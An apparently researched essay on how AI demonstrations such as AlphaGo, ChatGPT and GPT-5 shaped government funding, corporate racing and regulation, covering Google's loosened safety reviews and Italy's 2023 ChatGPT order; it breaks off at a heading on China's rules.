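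Worried voters don't always move politicians. In research that Bruinsma and colleagues review, US state legislators were very responsive to public opinion, whereas Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, so it matters more in Sweden if politicians keep quiet. Bruinsma and colleagues searched a Swedish newspaper archive from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. The number rose markedly from January 2023, mostly because of pieces about near-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, more than twice as many as politicians, who wrote three about near-term risks and none about long-term ones.

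The sample is small, and newspaper editors chose what went into it. Swedish politicians may also have left the subject to the European Union, which was already writing the AI law that Sweden would have to apply.

The best evidence of a change among officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a survey of random samples of people elected in counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The paper also gives counts of bills for the same two years.

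| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials who wanted government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans among them | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats among them | 75% | 84% |
| Local officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills introduced in state legislatures | about 35 | 191 |

The 2022 figure for the states follows from the paper's statement that the number rose by 440%.

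General support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points, but support did not change statistically significantly for any of the fifteen specific policies the researchers asked about. Expectations about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly either. In Kingdon's terms, more officials saw a problem, but their views of the available solutions changed little. Each person answered only five of the fifteen policy questions, so the researchers could have missed a modest shift.

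About half the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The two surveys also reached different people, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. Local officials also do not write national law, although Seattle's AI guidelines did influence Washington state's.

Most often, the process stalled after a bill was introduced. Of the 191 state AI bills in 2023, 14 became law that year, or about 7%. Many of these laws dealt with narrow subjects such as police use of AI or faked political advertising, and some only set up a group to study the issue. The number of proposals in Congress doubled, but it passed no comprehensive law, mainly for lack of consensus. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort and may win some publicity, so the number of bills is a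 better measure of attention than of progress towards regulation.

A missing draft is a less visible break, because it leaves nothing to count. The White House's half-formed proposals after Mythos are an example.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI often speak of a warning shot, an event that reveals a danger before it causes irreparable damage. Some think governments will act seriously only after such an event, and that the task until then is to prepare. Their main example is ChatGPT. Researchers had been publishing on the risks of AI for years, but many national plans and international talks began only after its launch.

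Kingdon's findings suggest that if policy windows close within months and proposals take years to develop, the drafting has to happen before the issue gets attention. Lawmakers may also act only after several events, and arguments made after one can be reused after the next, so a missed window isn't a complete loss.

Other people in the same field think it is a mistake to count on shocks to prompt regulation. The public's reaction is hard to predict and a poor measure of danger. ChatGPT amazed people who had never used anything like it, but the reasoning models that followed, which work through a problem at length before answering, impressed far fewer, because only someone with a hard scientific or technical problem could easily see the improvement. Officials whose opinions change with every launch cannot plan for a technology that will take years to regulate. The first event alarming enough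 to make them act might be the disaster that regulation was supposed to prevent.

A shock also gives everybody a chance to promote their own proposals. The one that is ready may be a subsidy, or a law that prevents states from regulating AI, and rivals may speed up their AI development in the meantime. Much of the policy activity that followed ChatGPT did not last.

People who distrust shocks would rather give governments a steady supply of information through required developer disclosures, regular testing of new models, or demonstrations built for legislators. The dispute is then over whether a legislature will pass a costly rule because of such information when the public is focused on something else. The history that Baumgartner and Jones collected suggests that governments make small changes this way but seldom large ones.

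That supports preparing for a shock but not waiting for one. The specialists Kingdon described got used to a proposal by seeing it debated, amended and often defeated. A bill that fails in a quiet year can therefore be part of the preparation, and its sponsors may win some of the smaller changes right away.

### When a launch disappoints

A launch can also convince officials that they have less to worry about. OpenAI's long-awaited launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went badly, and many people concluded that AI progress was slowing. Commentators on AI policy feared that this would give officials such as David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, a false sense of security. GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning models had helped persuade officials to take advanced AI seriously, and the commentators thought the GPT-5 launch might have undone much of that.

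Judging a whole technology by one product was a mistake. A company's public model depends on what the company can afford to run for a very large number of users, as well as on what its researchers can build. Anthropic announced Mythos eight months after GPT-5.

A disappointing launch may influence lawmaking more easily than an impressive one. An impressive launch can help pass a law only if lawmakers notice it and stay interested through drafting and the vote, while a disappointing one can stall a bill if a few sponsors lose interest or a reluctant committee chair uses it as a reason to postpone a hearing. Nobody has to explain the delay publicly, so the effect is also hard to detect.

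The evidence that GPT-5 had this effect is limited, and most of it comes from people who already wanted stricter rules. Sacks was already arguing against such rules in January 2025, when he cited DeepSeek's R1 in defence of revoking Biden's order. GPT-5's launch probably confirmed his view more than it changed it. A survey of undecided legislators before and after the launch, like the one around ChatGPT's, would be better evidence than the commentary.

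## AlphaGo and the national AI programmes of South Korea and China

AlphaGo is a test case for the idea that an impressive but harmless feat moves politicians to spend money more readily than to write rules. South Korea's government announced a large AI programme two days after the first match ended, and China's government published its own sixteen months later.

### Two matches and their audiences

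Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so a program cannot win by checking them all. According to Quartz, the usual forecast in 2014 was that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game.

Google put the Chinese online audience for the 2016 AlphaGo match at 60 million. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee puts it at more than 280 million and says most Americans barely noticed the games. The two figures may measure different things, but Chinese interest was real. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked for the year right after the match, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

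In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, then 19, in Wuzhen, China. Google DeepMind organised the event with the Chinese government and the country's Go association, but censors still blocked Google's broadcast, and Chinese television didn't show the match. An editor at a Shanghai streaming company told Quartz that the company had already sent staff to the venue when it received the ban on 19 May, four days before the first game.

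Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* explains the ban as a way to hide the champion's humiliation, and Jeffrey Ding also suspects wounded national pride. But Mcdonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, found the motive unclear. Chinese newspapers briefly reported Ke's first defeat without mentioning Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking. This coverage fits a quarrel with Google better than embarrassment about losing. Whatever the reason, most Chinese people could not watch the second match live, so if public excitement influenced Beijing, it came mainly from the first match.

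### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016 President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting and called AlphaGo a wake-up call, according to The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. The government said it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020. Some of the money would fund research at a new institute that private companies were setting up near Seoul, GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported.

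South Korea's government was unusually plain about what triggered its decision, but most of the money was not new. 이, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates science spending, estimated what the country would have spent anyway in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* (a study of investment priorities for AI). The 2016 budget included 135 billion won for AI and related fields, which projected forward to 744 billion won by 2020. That left about 260 billion won of new money, roughly a quarter of the headline figure.

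The projection uses a broad definition of AI. Brain science received more than a third of the 2016 funding, while machine learning, the family of techniques behind AlphaGo, received about 2%. 이 describes ministries and companies competing for the promised grants, some of them by relabelling existing projects as AI.

*인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (오, 윤 and colleagues, 2015), a proposal to make South Korea more competitive in AI, took four months to prepare and went to the government's science advisory council in December 2015, three months before the AlphaGo match. The two days between the match and the government's announcement were too short to design a five-year programme, so officials very likely drew on work of this sort. The match probably determined the date of the announcement and the size of the budget in it, and it may have brought AI a few hundred billion won that other fields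 wanted.

The commitment lasted. In August 2016 the government chose AI as one of its national strategic projects, with a budget of 768 billion won, which may partly overlap with the original trillion. The new institute opened that October, and a longer-term plan followed in December, according to SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute. The constitutional court removed Park from office in March 2017, but her successor's government announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure in May 2018, OpenGov Asia reported. The South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) still opens with AlphaGo's victory, which it describes as perhaps only the beginning of AI.

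South Korea's later spending on AI can be explained by competition with other countries, without reference to AlphaGo. In September 2025 the government enlarged a fund for AI, chips, biotechnology and other industries to 150 trillion won. *South Korea to expand fund for AI, strategic industries* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the president justified the increase by intensifying global competition.

### What China planned

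China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets targets for three dates (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

| Target date | Position | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries | Rules promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
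| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, and an ability to assess AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws |

Jeffrey Ding cites an estimate that the core industry, which covers basic techniques, chips and other general-purpose components, would produce only about 15 billion yuan in 2017. The plan's target therefore amounted to a tenfold increase in three years.

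The case that AlphaGo led to all this depends on a few witnesses. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times in July 2017 that AlphaGo had played a part in the plan. According to Jeffrey Ding's summary, they called it a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy immediately. The newspaper did not name them, so it is hard to judge how close they were to the decision. AI professors also benefit when a government believes AI is urgent. Their account is more credible because they had been consulted on the plan and spoke within days of its release.

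Wang Shengjin, a Tsinghua University professor who gave his name, described a more modest effect. He said that before AlphaGo he and his colleagues had discussed how to apply AI without a clear idea of how to do it, and that the program provided a vivid example. His remark appeared in a New York Times article of May 2017, which the archive News Sniffer preserves. In the same article, Chinese computer scientists said that officials responded quickly to AlphaGo with new programmes and more money, so that claim was circulating two months before the plan came out.

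Kai-Fu Lee is a good source on the mood among Chinese investors and founders, because he worked with them every day. His evidence about the government is mostly that the national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie lost. That is weak evidence, because the State Council's text was completed on 8 July, six weeks after the last game, and officials could hardly have written a national plan with goals up to 2030 from scratch in that time. The Belfer Center traces the plan's targets to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat, but it is summarising Lee's book, so it adds no independent evidence.

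### What was already under way

Jeffrey Ding concludes that the plan formalised efforts that local governments, companies and ministries had already begun, and the order of events supports him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | China launches Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing that includes robotics |
| July 2015 | The Internet Plus plan calls for using AI in new services |
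| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan and aim for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan |
| July 2016 | China names fifteen scientific "megaprojects", and AI is not among them |
| October and December 2016 | The White House publishes three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
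| July 2017 | The State Council issues the New Generation plan |

China's three-year AI plan came two months after the Seoul match, but four agencies issued it jointly and it built on Internet Plus, so most of it was probably drafted before the match. The megaprojects are harder to reconcile with the idea that the match suddenly changed Chinese policy. Four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, China settled its list of scientific megaprojects up to 2030 without including AI, and it added AI only after the American reports.

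Those reports are therefore a rival explanation for the Chinese plan. Baidu searches for AI also jumped when the first of them appeared, and some analysts saw similarities between them and the plan. Chinese defence planners had already put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014. Jeffrey Ding considers American influence a reasonable hypothesis but warns that analysts easily assume other governments react as their own would. The US also published its AI strategy without much public excitement about Go, so a country did not need an AlphaGo shock to write one.

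Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had also invested in AI well before the plan, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). In November 2017 the government named them, with the voice-recognition company iFlytek, as a "national team" and gave each a field to lead, though none of these was a new initiative. After describing Ke Jie's defeat, Newsweek (2019) cites the $4.5 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI, but that sum covers the five years to 2017, most of which came before both matches.

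Bureaucratic rivalry also contributed to China's AI plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) see the influence of the science ministry, which was losing power and could regain some by tying its programmes to AI. Such a ministry would have welcomed a famous defeat by a foreign machine, whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

AlphaGo most plausibly gave people who already wanted an AI programme a better argument for one, and so helped AI go from one priority among dozens to having its own national plan. The content of the plan and the first funding had other sources. Nobody has shown how much later the plan would have come without AlphaGo.

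### How far the Sputnik comparison holds

The original Sputnik moment led to lasting changes in American law and budgets. In February 1958, four months after the Soviet launch, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency. By the end of July Congress had passed the act creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and in late August it passed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion over four years into education, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and languages. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966.

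Sputnik did not prompt all of that spending. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, Kennedy promised to land on the Moon, so the largest expense depended on a second shock. As with AlphaGo, work had begun before the surprise, since the US already had a satellite programme when Sputnik launched.

China's response looks smaller and slower beside this. It came sixteen months after the Seoul match and set up an office, led by the science ministry, to coordinate fifteen other bodies, rather than a new agency. In his part of the DigiChina analysis, Creemers points out that a Moon landing was a simple, clear objective, whereas the AI plan resembled a long wish list, with some items included only to placate rival departments. He also warns against dismissing the plan, because drafting such a document takes political capital and funding follows.

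The US was only slightly behind in 1957, but China was far behind in 2018, when Jeffrey Ding's rough index of AI capability gave it 17 points and the US 33. In the race models, a player that far behind does best to build up its knowledge, and China's plan, which runs to 2030, looks much more like that than like a sprint. Neither the South Korean nor the Chinese government is known to have pushed anyone to release a system early or skip tests because of AlphaGo. Both set up state programmes to catch up, which is racing, but the evidence does not show that it was the harmful kind.

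Comparisons of AlphaGo with Sputnik tend to overlook the treaties that followed Sputnik. Six years after the launch, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty barred nuclear weapons from orbit. Sputnik was not the only cause, since the test ban also followed the Cuban missile crisis, when both sides had seen how close they could come to war. No similar treaty followed AlphaGo, because a match between a company and a Go player gave governments nothing to trade in one.

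The phrase "Sputnik moment" can also be used to argue for spending, in both China and the United States. In 2017, Chinese scientists could use it to ask for funds, and Axios used China's supposed Sputnik moment to question the Trump administration's plans to cut American spending on science.

### Why a board game produced no rules

Neither match appears to have led to a binding rule in South Korea or China. At the March 2016 meeting, Park said she wanted to overhaul regulation while helping private research centres, which suggests she meant to reduce obstacles for industry. The Chinese plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and promised to legislate in stages, with laws by 2025, a promise that Creemers and colleagues thought unusually foresighted. But the plan itself was not law, and China's binding rules on generative AI came only in 2023, after ChatGPT.

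AlphaGo gave legislators in South Korea and China little to regulate. It had no customers, and it had beaten only professional players who had agreed to the match. Its developer was a foreign company, so a national rule would have applied to domestic firms that had not yet built anything comparable.

AlphaGo's success turned Chinese officials towards strategy, since Go is a contest of planning against an opponent and Chinese tradition links it with military thought. In April 2016, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, took part in a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. The workshop is some of the firmest evidence that Chinese officials paid attention to AlphaGo at all, because the match is in the title of its published summary. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the commission's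 science and technology arm, later spoke of a coming era of "intelligentized" warfare, according to Lawfare. For officials with these concerns, AlphaGo's win was a reason to build better AI.

China did have a discussion about AI safety. A book from the research institute of the internet company Tencent called for strong regulation of AI, while other leading figures in the field dismissed the idea. But that debate drew more on international statements of principle than on AlphaGo.

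The one game AlphaGo lost in Seoul offered a lesson about safety. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*, Lee Sedol said afterwards that he had exploited the program's weaknesses, including its poor response to surprises. A year later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said his team believed it had fixed that gap, but that there could be many others that neither the program nor its makers knew about. A regulator might have taken this as a reason to require tests before anyone trusted such a system with a car or a weapon, but President Park responded to the match by asking her officials to speed up.

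## ChatGPT and the rush by companies and investors

AlphaGo gave governments a reason to fund AI, but unlike ChatGPT, it did not threaten to take customers from any company. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, Google had reassigned staff, revised its plans for 2023 and begun to loosen its safety reviews.

### An old model that more people could use

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and the technology behind it was not new. OpenAI built it from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. Developers could already pay to connect their own software to similar models through OpenAI's API. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said standard tests showed no substantial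 difference in raw ability between the models.

In a talk reported by Local News Matters, Schulman recalled that nobody at OpenAI was especially excited about the chatbot, because the company had already trained a much stronger model. Thirty or forty friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but they didn't rave about it. Schulman thinks it caught on mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models, though it may also have made things up a little less often. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected an outside developer to build something like it first. Nobody quite did, perhaps partly because OpenAI's rules had long forbidden many of the chatbots that developers wanted to make.

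OpenAI's competitors had similar systems. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. Tiku (2023) reports in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe. For example, BlenderBot changed the subject when a user asked about religion. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Tiku that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

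Rivals therefore learned a great deal from ChatGPT about what people wanted, but little about what was possible. This mattered most to Google, which earned more than 80% of its revenue from digital advertising. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz that someone who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on an ad.

### Google's code red

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on, in 2017. In 2020 the company announced a chatbot called Meena but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. From August 2022 Google let a limited number of people try a successor, LaMDA.

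In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red". The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's entire agenda changed in nine days. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who were usually cautious about new technology. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

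Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had largely stayed away since 2019, came back to review the plans. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Grant and Metz reported that it had reassigned people from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to build AI products until its conference in May.

Not all 20 products were a response to ChatGPT. At that first meeting, the council was already reviewing plans for May, including an image generator and a third version of the app through which people could try LaMDA. Google can hardly have come up with all of this in two weeks, so some of the products were probably existing projects that now had a deadline and the chief executive's attention. The chatbot, the search demonstration and the company's speed are better evidence of a reaction. A Google employee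 who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its project timelines and was trying to respond "super quickly".

Google also expected more pressure for AI regulation, but this did not persuade it to slow down. In the presentation that listed the products, it attributed this pressure to growing concern about misinformation, harmful content, bias and copyright.

### What happened to Google's safety reviews

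The same presentation is the strongest written evidence that a demonstration led a company to loosen its safety reviews. Google described a "Green Lane" to get faster approval from the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics. Product teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Altman said publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Google kept accuracy and safety as priorities for the chatbot in search. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb toxic content, danger and misinformation but not to prevent them altogether.

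A presentation shows what managers wanted, which may not be what happened. Two accounts from April 2023 describe what they did next. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, relies on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. It reports that in December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, told her team that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready to launch. They still needed 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

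The other account, in Communications Today, describes a recording in which Gennai recalled Walker telling the review council that releasing AI was "the company priority" and that the executives should state their concerns and get in line. Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

Google released its chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out, despite objections from staff. In February an employee had written on an internal message board that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed that recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

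Gennai disputes much of this. She said Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the document. A group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. But neither she nor Google denied that reviewers had thought the product was not ready. The disagreement was about whether the reviewers' opinion should have been decisive.

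This is racing in the harmful sense, because Google lowered its requirements and released a product earlier in response to a rival. It also passes the attribution test that most cases fail, since managers named the cause in internal documents at the time. However, the case is limited as evidence because Google's ethics reviews were already weak before the code red. Two employees said that most were voluntary, and Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. The dangers were also small compared with the catastrophes in the race models. Employees worried about biased answers, false statements and bad advice, such as landing instructions that would have crashed a plane.

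Google and the US Department of Justice disagreed about how much safety had to do with Google's earlier restraint (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). At an antitrust trial in October 2023, Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that the company had held back its chatbot because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". The department argued that Google had done so to protect its search monopoly, and pointed to how quickly the company moved once Microsoft entered the market. On Raghavan's account, competition overcame a precaution, while on the department's it ended a delay that kept a useful product from consumers. Tiku's interviews suggest that Google had both motives, since employees knew that a chatbot would leave less room for advertising and also feared that the company would be liable for harmful answers.

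### Microsoft, Meta and Baidu

Microsoft was pushing to build AI into its products before ChatGPT was released, so its February 2023 announcement of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, was not a reaction to ChatGPT. The company had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the spring of 2022, Microsoft's ethics specialists wrote that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. That summer, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried OpenAI's newest model, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. In October, before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft broke up most of one of its largest ethics teams.

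ChatGPT's success did add urgency. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to launch wins in the long run, and that the difference can be a matter of weeks. That month Microsoft laid off the rest of the ethics team, although its chief responsible AI officer said that hundreds of employees still worked on the subject. Microsoft put new limits on its Bing chatbot after users reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

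Meta changed direction a little later. Its last release before ChatGPT was Galactica, a model for scientific writing, which it withdrew after three days of criticism. By January 2023 employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI projects faster. The New York Times reports that about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, LeCun warned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that AI could make Facebook and Instagram extinct.

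Meta's researchers in Paris had a language model almost ready for release, but the legal and policy teams objected that it could help people with bad intentions and attract regulators. In late January Zuckerberg decided to go ahead and reorganised parts of the company around AI. Meta released the model, LLaMA, to 4,000 outside researchers, and within days someone posted it on the message board 4chan. ChatGPT therefore played no part in the model's development, but it probably influenced Zuckerberg's decision to overrule the lawyers.

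*Search War!* recounts that the Chinese search company Baidu announced its own chatbot in February 2023, the same week as Google and Microsoft. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March, and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba followed with Tongyi Qianwen in April. Both companies had been developing language models for years, but ChatGPT seems to have led them, like Google, to turn their research projects into products with launch dates.

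### How the money moved

Share prices reacted first. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' tasks. Programmers score high on this measure and health care workers low (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The researchers sorted companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return on buying shares in the most exposed group while betting against the least exposed. This portfolio gained 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The 2024 version of the paper, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, put the gain at 0.44% a day, which comes to about the same over two weeks. By the end of March 2023, the gain had reached 9.4%, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

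The result supports the idea that ChatGPT changed beliefs more than it changed what AI could do. Investors could have bought these shares in the previous months, when similar models were already on sale, but the gap opened only when the public began to use the chatbot. The study measures what investors expected from companies that might use AI to do their employees' work, an effect separate from the gains of companies that sell AI products, so it is not evidence of racing. Two weeks is also a short period, and the longer one includes the launches of Bing's chatbot, Bard and OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-4.

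Investors could also push companies to hurry. In February 2023 Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Dataconomy (2023) attributes the drop partly to fear that the company was falling behind Microsoft. Such a loss might lead a company to check its products more carefully or to catch up faster. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

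Venture capital was already flowing into generative AI before ChatGPT's launch. Investors put in $2.1 billion in 2022, up 425% since 2020, according to PitchBook figures in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Former Google researchers had also founded Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and other start-ups before ChatGPT. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts more kinds of private investment, recorded $25.2 billion for generative AI in 2023, about eight times its own figure for 2022. Microsoft's new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, was part of that surge, but the press had reported talks about it in October 2022, before the launch.

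Spending on data centres and chips was timed differently. The table shows capital spending by two of the companies that reacted to ChatGPT, taken from their financial reports.

| Year | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $31 billion | $32 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | $28 billion |
| 2024 | $53 billion | $39 billion |
| 2025 | $91 billion | $72 billion |
| 2026, as forecast early that year | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion |

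In the first full year after ChatGPT's release, Alphabet's spending barely rose and Meta's fell. Meta had already begun to rebuild its computing systems for AI, which an internal memo had called for in September 2022, two months before the release. The rebuild increased its capital spending by about $4 billion a quarter, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2023). Meta also paused or cancelled data centres in four places while it changed their design, which helps explain why its spending fell.

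The spending boom came in 2024 and later, partly because companies needed time to find land, power and chips. By then they had also seen GPT-4, a series of competing models and paying business customers, and each year's budget responded to the previous year's results. It is similarly hard to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 Nvidia's shares had outperformed the Nasdaq index by a factor of ten since ChatGPT's launch, but that comparison does not show that the launch caused the gain. ChatGPT plausibly explains the reorganisations of early 2023 and a large share of that year's venture investment, but not all of the hundreds of billions spent in 2026.

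### Would the race have begun anyway?

Pichai has suggested that Google was not far behind when ChatGPT launched. In a 2025 interview, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). He said the product still had many problems in 2022 and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

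He had an obvious reason to say so, but other evidence points the same way. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told the Washington Post that the company had planned to release LaMDA at the end of 2022. Microsoft was building its Bing chatbot, and Anthropic had chosen to hold back its own chatbot, Claude. OpenAI had finished training a stronger model, and start-ups such as Perplexity already offered search by chatbot. With so many companies so close to a release, one of them would very likely have put out something popular in 2023.

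The weakness of this argument is that several companies had released chatbots without starting a rush. BlenderBot came out in August 2022 and drew little attention. Google had kept its chatbots from the general public since 2020, and its reasons, whether safety or advertising, would still have applied in 2023. Engineers had sent memos for years proposing chat features in search, without changing the company's position. Something had to show Google's executives that waiting put the business at risk.

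Without ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot would probably have triggered Google's code red, in February or March 2023 instead of December 2022. Microsoft's launch was a direct attack on Google's main product, and Nadella said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". This scenario still includes a public demonstration by a competitor, so it supports the view that no single launch was essential better than the view that launches do not matter.

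A few months could still make a difference to safety. Google released Bard at about the time Pichai says it might have launched a chatbot anyway, so the hurry may have had less effect on the release date than on how much weight reviewers' objections carried. If Google had not been responding to a rival's success, those two reviewers might have obtained a delay, as their predecessors did with Meena.

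The pattern has since repeated, with OpenAI reacting to Google. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which scored well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and in early December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. He postponed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT and told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. In describing the memo, Goldman mentions delayed products but no shortened safety tests.

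## ChatGPT and the laws that followed

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and within two weeks Google's executives were reviewing their response. Italy's privacy regulator issued the first binding government order against the chatbot four months after the launch. By the end of 2023, Italy had imposed and lifted a temporary ban, China had binding rules in force, the European Union (EU) had a political agreement on a law, the United States had an executive order, and Britain had hosted a summit. These responses differed mainly because of what each government had prepared before the launch and how many people had to agree.

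### Italy's order

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used emergency powers to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect at once, and ChatGPT went offline in the country. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU privacy law that lets national authorities restrict the use of personal data.

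The authority objected to how OpenAI collected data and to the lack of any age check. OpenAI offered the service to users over 13, but younger children could get answers unsuited to their age, according to a later decision (Garante Privacy, 2024). ChatGPT had also leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details on 20 March, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

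OpenAI wrote to the authority on 3 April, and its managers met the commissioners by video two days later. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023) and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet seven of them. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, and let people object to that use, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask users their age, and correct false statements about people or delete their data if correction was impossible. The other two conditions, a plan for real age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned two days before the 30 April deadline, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*.

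The order named ChatGPT, so the product clearly played a role, but its abilities played a much smaller one. None of the nine conditions limited what the model could do. Birkland's account of focusing events would lead us to expect officials to act on a data leak, because it harms identifiable people. The launch mattered because it gave OpenAI a mass audience, and with it a great deal of personal data that the company could mishandle.

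Data protection authorities in the other EU countries could apply the same law, but none blocked ChatGPT that spring. The GDPR therefore allowed a quick order but did not guarantee one. Italy's ban lasted about four weeks, and the Italian authority's investigation continued until November 2024.

### China's second set of rules

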